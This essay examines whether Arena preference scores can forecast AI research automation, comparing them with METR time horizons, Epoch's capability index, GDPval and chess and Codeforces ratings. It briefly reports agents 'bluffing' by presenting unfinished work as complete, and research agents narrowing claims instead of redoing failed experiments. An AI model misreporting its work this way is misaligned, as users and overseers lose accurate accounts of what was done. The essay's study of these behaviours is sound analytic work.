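| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 1,177 | 1,247 | +70 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1,209 | 1,285 | +76 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1,336 | 1,398 | +62 |

All four were further above the line than GPT-5, which was 24 to 36 points above it. The leading models had been above this "trend" since 2023, so GPT-5's position was not new.

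The post seems to have compared GPT-5 with the trend for open models. A rough fit to the best open models at each date in the backtest rises by about 160 points a year, almost exactly the post's slope. Open models started far behind the leading companies' models and were catching up, so their trend line is steeper but lower.

Changes in Arena's scale also account for much of the excess. GPT-4.5's score rose 45 points between March and December 2025, 43 of them by mid-October, although the model did not change. Subtracting 45 points from the newer scores puts them roughly on the old scale. GPT-5 then falls to between 1,385 and 1,397, slightly below the line, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 26 points above it. R1, the only open model among them, is within 2 points of its predicted score. The size of the correction is uncertain because other models gained more than GPT-4.5 did, but a larger correction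 would leave even less of the excess to attribute to persuasion.

Models may still have become more persuasive, and the evidence that voters often miss factual errors gives some reason to suspect they did. But the comparison is not evidence of this, because it used the wrong trend and the scale had changed.

### What a forecast of 1,620 would mean

Extending the post's formula to December 2026 gives a top score of about 1,620, though the post itself contains no forecast for that date. For 22 November 2026 the formula gives 1,612. Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard that day with 1,527, which is 85 points below the formula's line. The post had found no frontier model at or below that line in 2025.

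The slower line of 77 points a year, from the agent data, gives about 1,470 for December 2026 on the early-2025 scale. Adding the 45 points that GPT-4.5 gained, or the 60 that GPT-4o gained, raises the forecast to about 1,515 or 1,530, very close to the actual top score. Some of this success is luck, because the forecast started too low and then rose too fast. The same line gives about 1,336 for March 2025, when the best model already had 1,404.

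On the current leaderboard, a model scoring 1,620 would be 93 points above Gemini 4 Carbon and would win about 63% of battles against it. But what a score means depends on the leaderboard. In Arena's category for software and IT services, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,549 on the same day, so a model scoring 1,620 there would lead it by only 71 points, with an expected win rate of 60%.

A forecaster who expected a top score of 1,620, as the steep line predicted, rather than 1,527 would have been more than a year ahead of events at the slower line's pace. Yet neither score corresponds to a known result on RE-Bench, because the team fitted its sigmoid to the Arena scale of early 2025. To use the new scores, someone would have to test current models on RE-Bench and fit the second step again.

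Once such a fit exists, the forecast date depends heavily on the slope. Suppose the fit showed that models reach the expert score at 100 points above the current leader. The milestone would be seven and a half months away at 159 points a year and almost sixteen months away at 77.

### ForecastBench and the betting markets

Another project used Arena scores to study when AI models will match the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the probabilities that models and people assign to future events once the outcomes are known. The people include superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50%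 gives a score of 0.25.

Among the models tested first, accuracy improved roughly linearly with Arena scores and with the logarithm of training compute. Extending the compute trend gave parity with superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10^26 operations. The 95% interval ran from about 9.7 × 10^25 to 8.7 × 10^28, a range of almost 900 times. xAI had already used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025.

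Superforecasters at first kept a modest lead over the leading models, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update of the benchmark by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. A forecaster who always gave a probability of 68% to whatever then happened would get about the same score. This result doesn't refute the projection, whose interval was wide enough to allow parity much later.

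ForecastBench gives people and models the same questions and scores their answers against actual events, and Arena does neither. An Arena score can be used to predict performance on ForecastBench because the superforecasters' results provide a threshold for comparison.

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi have also offered contracts on which company's model will lead Arena's text leaderboard on a given date. These contracts need no anchor because the leaderboard settles them. For the same reason, their prices contain information about future votes but not about what the winning model will be able to do.

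None of these forecasts gives a date for research automation. The RE-Bench milestone comes closest, but a model could reach it while people still chose the research questions, designed the experiments and interpreted the results.

### Whether correlation is enough

The case for relying on correlation is stronger than critics of Arena often allow. If Arena scores predict results on a benchmark that has its own human baseline, a forecaster doesn't need voters who understand research or a human with an Arena score. In the backtest, Arena scores predicted benchmark results with a typical error of 8 percentage points, better than compute or release date did. One plausible explanation is that a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, in which case whatever makes a model better at exams probably makes it better at chat too.

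However, the link also has to hold when companies change how they train their models, and so far it has held poorly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 ten months apart in 2025. On the text leaderboard of November 2026, GPT-4.5 ranks 96th and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort ranks 108th. Any sigmoid that depends only on the Arena score must therefore give the older model a slightly better result on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's announcements gave GPT-4.5 about 38% and GPT-5.2 about 80%. Even allowing for the benchmark's faults, that is a very large difference between two models that voters rate about equally.

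The likely reason is that companies began training models heavily on reasoning and on long tasks with tools, which improves programming agents far more than everyday chat. Shoe size similarly stops correlating with reading ability once children grow up, because their feet stop growing but their reading can still improve.

Refitting the sigmoid with newer models wouldn't solve the problem. If these two models were the only data at that Arena score, the best single prediction would be 59%, which is 21 points too high for one and 21 points too low for the other. Adding the release date as a second predictor would separate them, but most of the predictive power would then come from the date. Once many models have taken a benchmark over several years, a forecaster can estimate the trend directly from the benchmark results, so the Arena votes would add little.

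## Arena scores beside direct measures of AI research work

A forecaster who uses direct tests to measure the trend still has to decide which result would count as research automation. Companies and forecasting groups have proposed several definitions, and in 2026 the companies began publishing measurements to accompany them.

### Definitions and safety thresholds

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes two milestones. The first is an "automated research intern" that does clearly specified research tasks assigned by people, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached this milestone. The second is an automated AI researcher that would advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as intended) under human supervision. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028.

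OpenAI's evidence is mostly amounts of work and success rates. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

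Anthropic instead estimates how much of its research and development its Claude models do. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution by itself. Anthropic reports no work at that level.

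The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, a system that could take over all of a leading AI company's coding. One of its methods is to extend the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, until they reach a required length.

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development as automation. Research automation has already begun by that definition, but it hasn't begun even at Anthropic if the threshold is the top level of Anthropic's scale.

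None of these definitions uses a preference rating. Anthropic's safety threshold for automated research doesn't seem to use one either, since it concerns how much AI speeds up progress. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had by now also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR drew on benchmark results, records of computing use and staff interviews, so a 50-point change in Claude's Arena score would not have directly affected either judgement.

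### Four measures from February to August 2026

The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The table compares this with three other measures over roughly the same months. The March Arena score comes from Stanford HAI (2026), an institute that publishes a yearly review of AI. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR's time horizons come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

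| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Source | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's R&D that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Raj | Self-reported, and Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Best Arena text score | 1,503 (March) | 1,527 (22 November) | Stanford HAI; Arena | The later score is from three months after August |
| Best score on Epoch's index | 156.2 (5 February) | 162.5 (9 June, still the record in early August) | Epoch AI | Each score has a margin of about 3 points |
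| METR's 50% time horizon | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March) | Anthropic | The later value is at the limit of METR's tasks |

All four measures rose. Arena's 24-point gain corresponds to an expected win rate of 53% for the newer leader against the older one, even though Arena had three extra months to rise. Epoch's index gained about 6 points, close to its usual pace of 14 a year. METR's later value is a lower bound, so the true increase could be much larger than four hours.

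With two values per measure, any two rising measures will appear to move together. Arena scores rose 24 points while the share of work that Claude leads rose about 25 percentage points. It would be a very poor forecast to extend that relation and predict that Claude will lead all of Anthropic's research at a score of about 1,600. Many other things rose in those months too, and people would still be supervising all the work when the share reached 100%.

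Even the Anthropic series alone is too short to extrapolate, because it has only two values. A straight line and an S-shaped curve both fit them exactly, but the line gives 51% for February 2027 and the curve gives about 92%, taking the first value as 1%.

The share also depends on where the raters draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads". Mint reports that Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so around 64% was at AL3, the level just below "leads". If raters had moved a tenth of that work up a level, the share that Claude leads would have been about 32% instead of 26%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

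A rise from under 1% to 26% is still too large to be explained by a slight change in the raters' standards. It is good evidence that Anthropic's staff were delegating much larger pieces of work by August. An Arena score contains no comparable information about how people use a model.

### Measuring acceleration on an arbitrary scale

Epoch's index has no agreed threshold for research automation, and its scale is even more arbitrary than Arena's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which needs no user votes. Each model gets a number for capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Leaving aside the marks that a model could get by guessing, the formula has the form

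expected result = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that Pimpale and colleagues used. Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty changes nothing, as with Arena. But one can also double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes, and every expected result will again stay the same. Epoch therefore has to choose both a zero and the size of a point. Its table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, without margins of error, which suggests that these two models fix the scale. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use in their paper, the best models gain about 0.6 units a year, compared with 14 points on the index.

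The index does pick up differences that Arena's voters miss. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 have similar ranks on Arena's text leaderboard, but Epoch gives them 137.6 and 153.3, a difference of more than a year's progress at the usual pace. Stanford's March figures differ from Epoch's order as well. Among the leading companies' best Arena scores, OpenAI's 1,481 was below xAI's 1,495 and Anthropic's 1,503. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released that month, scored 156.5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.0 and Grok 4.20 at 152.1. (The March Arena board may not yet have included GPT-5.4, and the margins of the first two overlap.)

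An arbitrary scale can still show whether progress is speeding up. If a score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, its pace has doubled, and shifting the scale or changing the size of a point doesn't alter that. Ho and colleagues suggest watching for such an acceleration as an early warning that AI is automating AI research. In their simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling within two to three months.

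METR found an acceleration of about this size at Anthropic, which let it examine internal data and interview staff between mid-August and late October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, cautions that that version's scores, which draw on many private benchmarks, aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use but considered that share very uncertain.

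Arena scores for the same period don't even show whether progress sped up. From December 2025 to November 2026, the top score rose about 37 points a year. The earlier pace depends on the reference model because the 2025 scores drifted. It was about 59 points a year relative to GPT-4.5, which would mean progress then slowed by more than a third. It was about 38 relative to GPT-4o, which would mean the pace stayed level, and about 17 relative to Claude 3 Opus, which would mean it doubled.

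Arena's public leaderboard is also limited to models that people outside the companies that build them can use, and better statistics would not change that. METR's estimate included unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. If a company uses its strongest models for its research for months before releasing them, the leaderboard will show them late, and it may never show a model that the company doesn't release.

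METR's estimate also has serious weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low for predicting future progress, if automating more kinds of research task speeds up progress further. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

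In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much higher figure, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time, so the company works only about twice as fast. The work that AI can't speed up becomes the main limit on the pace of research.

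### Two research questions that agents could not answer

One of those parts may be deciding which experiments are worth doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is being given data that no longer resemble the data it started with.

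Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 of model use, a budget for graphics processors and web access. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about it beforehand, nine had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

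The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, poorly designed tests. The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried a handful of signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

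Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults while the agents were working. The agents' own review program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, even though both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent used better data, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

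Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these. If most progress comes from improving results on well-defined measures, agents could speed it up considerably without ever writing an acceptable paper.

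The result is compatible with the companies' figures. OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks under direction, and Claude can lead a task at Anthropic under human supervision. METR also limits its finding of doubled speed to "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

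### Why a vote on one answer would miss the difference

If a researcher who wrote one of these papers had typed its research question into Arena, two models would have suggested hypotheses and experiments within a minute or so. The researcher would probably have liked the suggestions, since the original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and interesting. But the researcher would have voted before any experiment had failed, and the agents made their worst mistakes when responding to failure.

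Voting on the finished papers would not solve the problem. If 60 of 100 expert voters preferred the Claude paper to one by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude would gain a lead of 70 points whether or not the papers were good enough to publish. The six-point scale distinguishes these cases because it includes a level at which a paper deserves acceptance, which a comparison between two papers lacks. Voters could press "both are bad", but a rating program that counts this as a tie would treat two worthless papers like two equally excellent ones.

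Ordinary voters would also struggle to judge the papers, since the in-depth reviews took experts days. Both authors complained that the writing was dense, so the papers might have lost votes for that alone.

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons would largely miss this difference too, because they rely on tasks with results that can be checked against a fixed standard. Anthropic reports that on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published studies from the original code and data, scores rose from about 20% to near-perfect in fifteen months. Reproducing a study is useful research work, but someone else has already chosen the question and found an approach that works.

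### What a horizon in hours offers

METR's time horizons have a similar mathematical form to Arena's ratings. Tasks take the place of opponents, and the chance that a model completes a task has the form

P(success) = σ(β × log2(H / t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, H is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Arena scores lack an anchor because Arena estimates the strength of both competitors from votes, which leaves a constant that can be added to every score. Time horizons are anchored because METR measures t by timing people, and adding a constant to all the horizons would contradict those measurements.

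The choice of a 50% success level greatly affects the horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. These values imply a β of about 0.41 and a 43% chance of success on an eight-hour task. The estimate was also rough, because METR had only 14 tasks of the relevant length. When METR later tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

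Forecasters also disagree about how long a time horizon AI needs to automate research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one, and METR's measurements do not establish that either value is right. Forecasters who use horizons, like those who use Arena scores, arguably still have to choose the most important number by judgement.

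However, the disagreement has only a limited effect on the date if horizons keep growing exponentially. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings (log2(3)). That delays the milestone by a little over six months if horizons double every four months, and by about eleven months if they double every seven. By contrast, the example Arena thresholds of 1,700 and 2,000 gave dates six years apart at 50 points a year.

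People can also use facts about work to argue about a horizon. They can ask how long real projects at an AI company take, how easily those projects can be divided into shorter tasks, and whether success half the time is enough. OpenAI's research intern, for instance, has to handle tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, so a horizon of 16 hours is clearly relevant to it. There is no similar way to argue that an automated researcher needs an Arena score of 1,700 rather than 2,000.

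The formula also makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and the same β as Opus 4.5, and each of the two research questions would take a person 500 hours. The formula gives the agent a 12% chance of success on each, and a 78% chance of failing both if the results are independent. The two rejections are therefore roughly what the formula predicts. If agents with that horizon began to succeed regularly on such projects, METR's measure would be underestimating their research ability. An Arena score of 1,500 doesn't imply any particular chance of success on a 500-hour project, so neither the rejections nor regular success would be evidence for or against it.

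## Rating systems that include humans, and what an anchor would require

METR's time horizons relate to human work because METR timed people on the tasks. A rating can also relate to human work if people compete in the same pool as the AI systems.

### Chess and Codeforces

Chess ratings have the same free constant as Arena ratings, so a rating of 2,500 means nothing by itself. But many thousands of people have chess ratings, and anyone can look up what they have achieved. FIDE, the international chess federation, requires a rating of 2,500 for the grandmaster title. A program that scores evenly against players rated around 2,500 gets about the same rating, so a chess player knows roughly how strong it is.

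Codeforces is a website where thousands of people at a time work on the same programming problems for two or three hours. Its ratings use the same formula for expected win rates. An AI system can get a rating there by having its results placed among those of the human contestants. If the system has rating R and human j has rating R_j, the system's expected place is

1 + the sum, over all humans j, of 1 / (1 + 10^((R − R_j)/400))

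Each term in the sum is the chance that a given human finishes ahead of the system. The system's rating for the contest is the value of R at which its expected place equals its actual place.

Suppose three people with ratings of 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400 enter, and the system comes second. R is then about 2,213, because at that rating the three people have chances of 3%, 23% and 75% of finishing ahead of the system. These add up to about 1, the number of people who did finish ahead. The calculation leaves no free constant, because the people already had ratings.

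OpenAI documented ratings of this kind in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). In simulated Codeforces contests, its o3 model earned a rating of 2,724, above 99.8% of human contestants, while the earlier o1 earned 1,673. In February 2026, Google reported a rating of 3,455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which very few people have ever exceeded.

A forecaster who wanted to know when AI would match a Codeforces grandmaster could have used a rating of 2,400 as the threshold, since the title begins there. This threshold comes from having people in the rating pool, and Arena's votes can't provide one. But it applies only to the activity in which those people earned their ratings, which is solving short problems that someone else has set and a program can mark in seconds.

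These scales drift too. In chess, one cause is young players who improve faster than their ratings. If a child rated 1,200 plays as well as someone rated 1,600, a 1,600-rated opponent should score 91% according to the ratings but will score only 50%. With K at 20, the opponent loses about 8 points per game on average without playing any worse. Enough such games can lower the ratings of a whole group of players.

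FIDE corrected for this kind of deflation on 1 March 2024. It raised standard ratings between 1,000 and 2,000 by 40% of their distance from 2,000, so a player at 1,500 moved to 1,700 without playing a game. A forecaster who had defined "club level" as 1,500 and predicted when a program would reach it would have had to raise the threshold to 1,700.

A rating also depends on which opponents a system meets, even when some of them are human. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind entered a neural network on Lichess, a free chess site. Its rating in fast games was 2,895 against people but 2,299 against other programs. One reason they gave was that people tended to resign in lost positions, whereas programs played on and took advantage of the network's clumsy endings. They also noted that people and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two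 sets of ratings may not match.

### The same work on two scales

Research has no established rating list of human competitors, but a test can compare AI output with human output directly. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, does this for tasks drawn from the everyday work of experienced professionals. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, which covers the test and a later adaptation of it, describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which OpenAI has published 220. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience. Other experts compare an AI model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or they are equally good.

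In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the professional in about 48% of comparisons, and GPT-4o did so in about 12%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

If there were no ties, 50% would mean that experts chose the AI's work as often as the professional's. OpenAI counts ties as wins for the AI, so parity is somewhat higher. For example, if a tenth of comparisons are ties, a model as good as the professionals wins 45% and ties 10%, for a score of 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 was probably below parity, and GPT-5.2 was above it unless ties were very common. These results therefore date the milestone of matching professionals on these tasks to roughly late 2025, which Arena scores could not have done.

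The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks in a different way. In GDPval-AA, each model works as an agent with a command line and web access. Three language models serve as a panel of judges, and one of them at a time compares two submissions for the same task. Artificial Analysis then fits ratings to the verdicts. Its arrangement is much cheaper than paying experts, so it can cover far more models, but the position of the human professional on the scale has changed with each version:

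| Test | What fixes the scale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Share of comparisons with a professional's work | GPT-5.5: 84.9% wins or ties |
| GDPval-AA, first version | An origin unrelated to human work; GPT-5 (medium) had exactly 1,000 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1,890 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (June 2026) | Human performance set at 1,000 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1,638 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 (November 2026) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) set at 1,600 | Claude Opus 5.5: 1,866 |

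Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,890 on the first scale and 252 points lower on the second. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the second scale together with the panel of judges and a higher limit on agent steps. Those changes may explain part of the difference, but most readers could not have told whether they did.

For a few months, GDPval-AA had a human baseline. GPT-5.5 scored 1,531 on the June version, 531 points above the professionals, which implies an expected win rate of about 95%. OpenAI's figure of 84.9% for the same model corresponds to a lead of 300 points, or less if ties count as half. The two tests used different judges and different agent software, so both figures could be right. But a forecaster who wanted to know how far the model was from a human professional would have had two answers for the same tasks, more than 200 points apart.

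The current version no longer has a human baseline. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes only comparisons between two models' submissions and gives no score for the professionals. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Claude Opus 5.5 was 266 points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so it should win about 82% of comparisons with that model, but the ratings don't show how often it would beat an accountant.

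Nor can the reader simply carry over the old value of 1,000, because the new version also changed the sizes of the gaps. It uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse submission. In its standard form, the chance that a judge records a win for A is

η × P + (1 − η) × (1 − P)

where P is the chance that A's submission is really better and η is the judge's reliability. Suppose η is 0.9. A recorded win rate of 76% then implies a P of about 82%, which is a gap of 266 points, whereas the ordinary fit would give 198. Artificial Analysis notes that the order of the models stayed largely the same, but a forecast depends on the distances.

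Artificial Analysis has since replaced GDPval-AA in its main index with AA-Briefcase, which tests office work by giving agents projects that would take a business several weeks. Part of the grading uses checklists. The company converts the share of checks each submission passes into ratings through artificial matches, in which the submission that passes more checks wins. A submission that passes 36 of 40 checks beats one that passes 30, just as one that passes 8 beats one that passes 2, so only the checklist scores show whether the work is good in absolute terms.

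### Why one human baseline is not enough

Even while GDPval-AA fixed human performance at 1,000, that baseline was a poor reference for the best models. Claude Fable 5 was rated 1,818 when the June version launched and, according to systems-analysis.ru, about 1,756 in July. If the baseline had not moved, the model's rating fell about 62 points relative to the professionals even though the model itself had not changed.

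At that distance, however, a 62-point difference is almost impossible to observe. With a rating of 1,818, the model should lose one in 112 comparisons with a professional, and with 1,756, one in 79. In 1,000 direct comparisons, that is about 9 losses versus about 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Once Artificial Analysis has a first estimate of the ratings, it also mostly pairs submissions from models with similar ratings. A top model's lead over the professionals therefore depends heavily on chains of comparisons through weaker models.

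In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (March 2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters in tests that save money by comparing every model with a single fixed one. They call the fixed model an "anchor", but it has no tie to anything outside the test.

The team used 22 models and 750 prompts. Most of the prompts were hard questions that users had asked on Chatbot Arena, and the rest were requests for creative writing. Five language models served as judges, and each compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of about 866,000 verdicts. For each judge, the team could then compare the ranking based on all pairs with the ranking based only on comparisons with one chosen model.

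Their measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the results for three comparison models were as follows:

| Comparison model | Tau against the full ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 231 | Tau against Arena's human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 |
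| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 11 | 0.581 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 |

OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst comparison model. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every model loses doesn't show which of them is better. Very weak comparison models also did badly, because the other models all tended to beat them. Models of middling strength gave the most accurate rankings, and the choice of comparison model mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

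Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated that, with o3 as the reference, such a test would need about 1,370 prompts to establish reliably that one model is better than another when it wins 55% of the comparisons that separate them. That is nearly twice as many prompts as the test has.

The study concerns rankings of models by other models, so it doesn't measure how well a human baseline works. But the reason for o3's poor result also applies to people. If the only human in the pool is an outstanding researcher whose work always beats the agents', the comparisons can't show whether the agents are improving, or how far ahead they are once they always win. A forecaster needs people at several skill levels in the pool, with AI systems in between to measure the distances between them.

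### Agent Arena

Agent Arena, the leaderboard for agents that Arena opened on 4 June 2026, also gets closer to real work, because people bring their own tasks to an agent on Arena's site. Arena records what happens. In one week shortly before the leaderboard opened, Arena counted about 160,000 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were "research and lookup".

The first leaderboard combined five signals, as Arena explains:

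- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

Arena picks the model for each session at random. If users chose the model themselves, they would probably give their hardest jobs to the one they trusted most, making it look worse than it is. Random choice gives every model a similar mix of users and tasks, so a difference in outcomes beyond chance is due to the model. Votes on single answers can't provide comparable evidence about long pieces of work.

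For each signal, Arena calculates a model's "net improvement" over the baseline, usually an equal mix of the models on offer:

net improvement = average outcome with this model − average outcome over the baseline mix

On an early copy of the leaderboard, Arena gave Grok 4.3 a net improvement of −25.1%, meaning that it did worse than the average of the models in the mix. The score doesn't show that users would have been better off without an agent.

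An invented example shows how the zero moves. Three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of tasks, and then a fourth arrives that succeeds in 90%:

| Model | Success rate | Net improvement before D | Net improvement after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +10 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | −10 |
| C | 40% | −10 | −20 |
| D | 90% | – | +30 |

A has gone from the best on the board to average, although it still succeeds in 60% of tasks. Adding the newcomer doesn't change A's 10-point lead over B or the success rates, and unlike the net improvements, the success rates have a natural zero. A forecaster would learn more from the success rates, which the headline score leaves out.

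The success rates would also have problems. Arena gives recent sessions more weight so that the leaderboard reflects current conditions, which helps users but makes it harder to track one model over several years. If people give agents harder work as agents improve, success rates can stay level while ability rises. Users can also only mark what they notice, and Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

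Arena has also redefined its signals. Until 30 September 2026, the steerability score measured only how an agent responded to a correction. Suppose one agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 5 of them when asked, while another makes 40 and fixes 30. The first would have scored 50% and the second 75%, even though the second left twice as many mistakes uncorrected. The new version covers every turn that can be judged, so an agent gets credit for being right the first time.

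On 12 October, Arena replaced the score for recovering from failed commands with one for failures per command, and reported that many models had shifted as a result. An update on 18 November changed the definitions again and added a new overall index. Each change probably made the leaderboard better at describing agents, but new scores can't be compared with older ones unless Arena recalculates the older scores, as it promised to do after the first two changes.

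### What a rating for AI research would need

None of these systems was built to show when AI can do research without people, but each has some part of what such a rating would need:

- Human researchers would have to be in the pool. They should range from doctoral students to leaders of their fields, so that an AI system always has some opponents close to its own level.
- The tasks would have to be whole pieces of research, including the choice of question and the response when an experiment fails. GDPval's tasks are single, well-specified deliverables. FrontierPhysics, which Artificial Analysis also runs, comes closer, since agents review literature, run simulations or analyses and submit a manuscript.
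- The judges would have to be able to tell a correct result from a convincing one, which may mean rerunning experiments. Even on GDPval, experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. Two judges who each pick the better submission 82% of the time would agree about that often.
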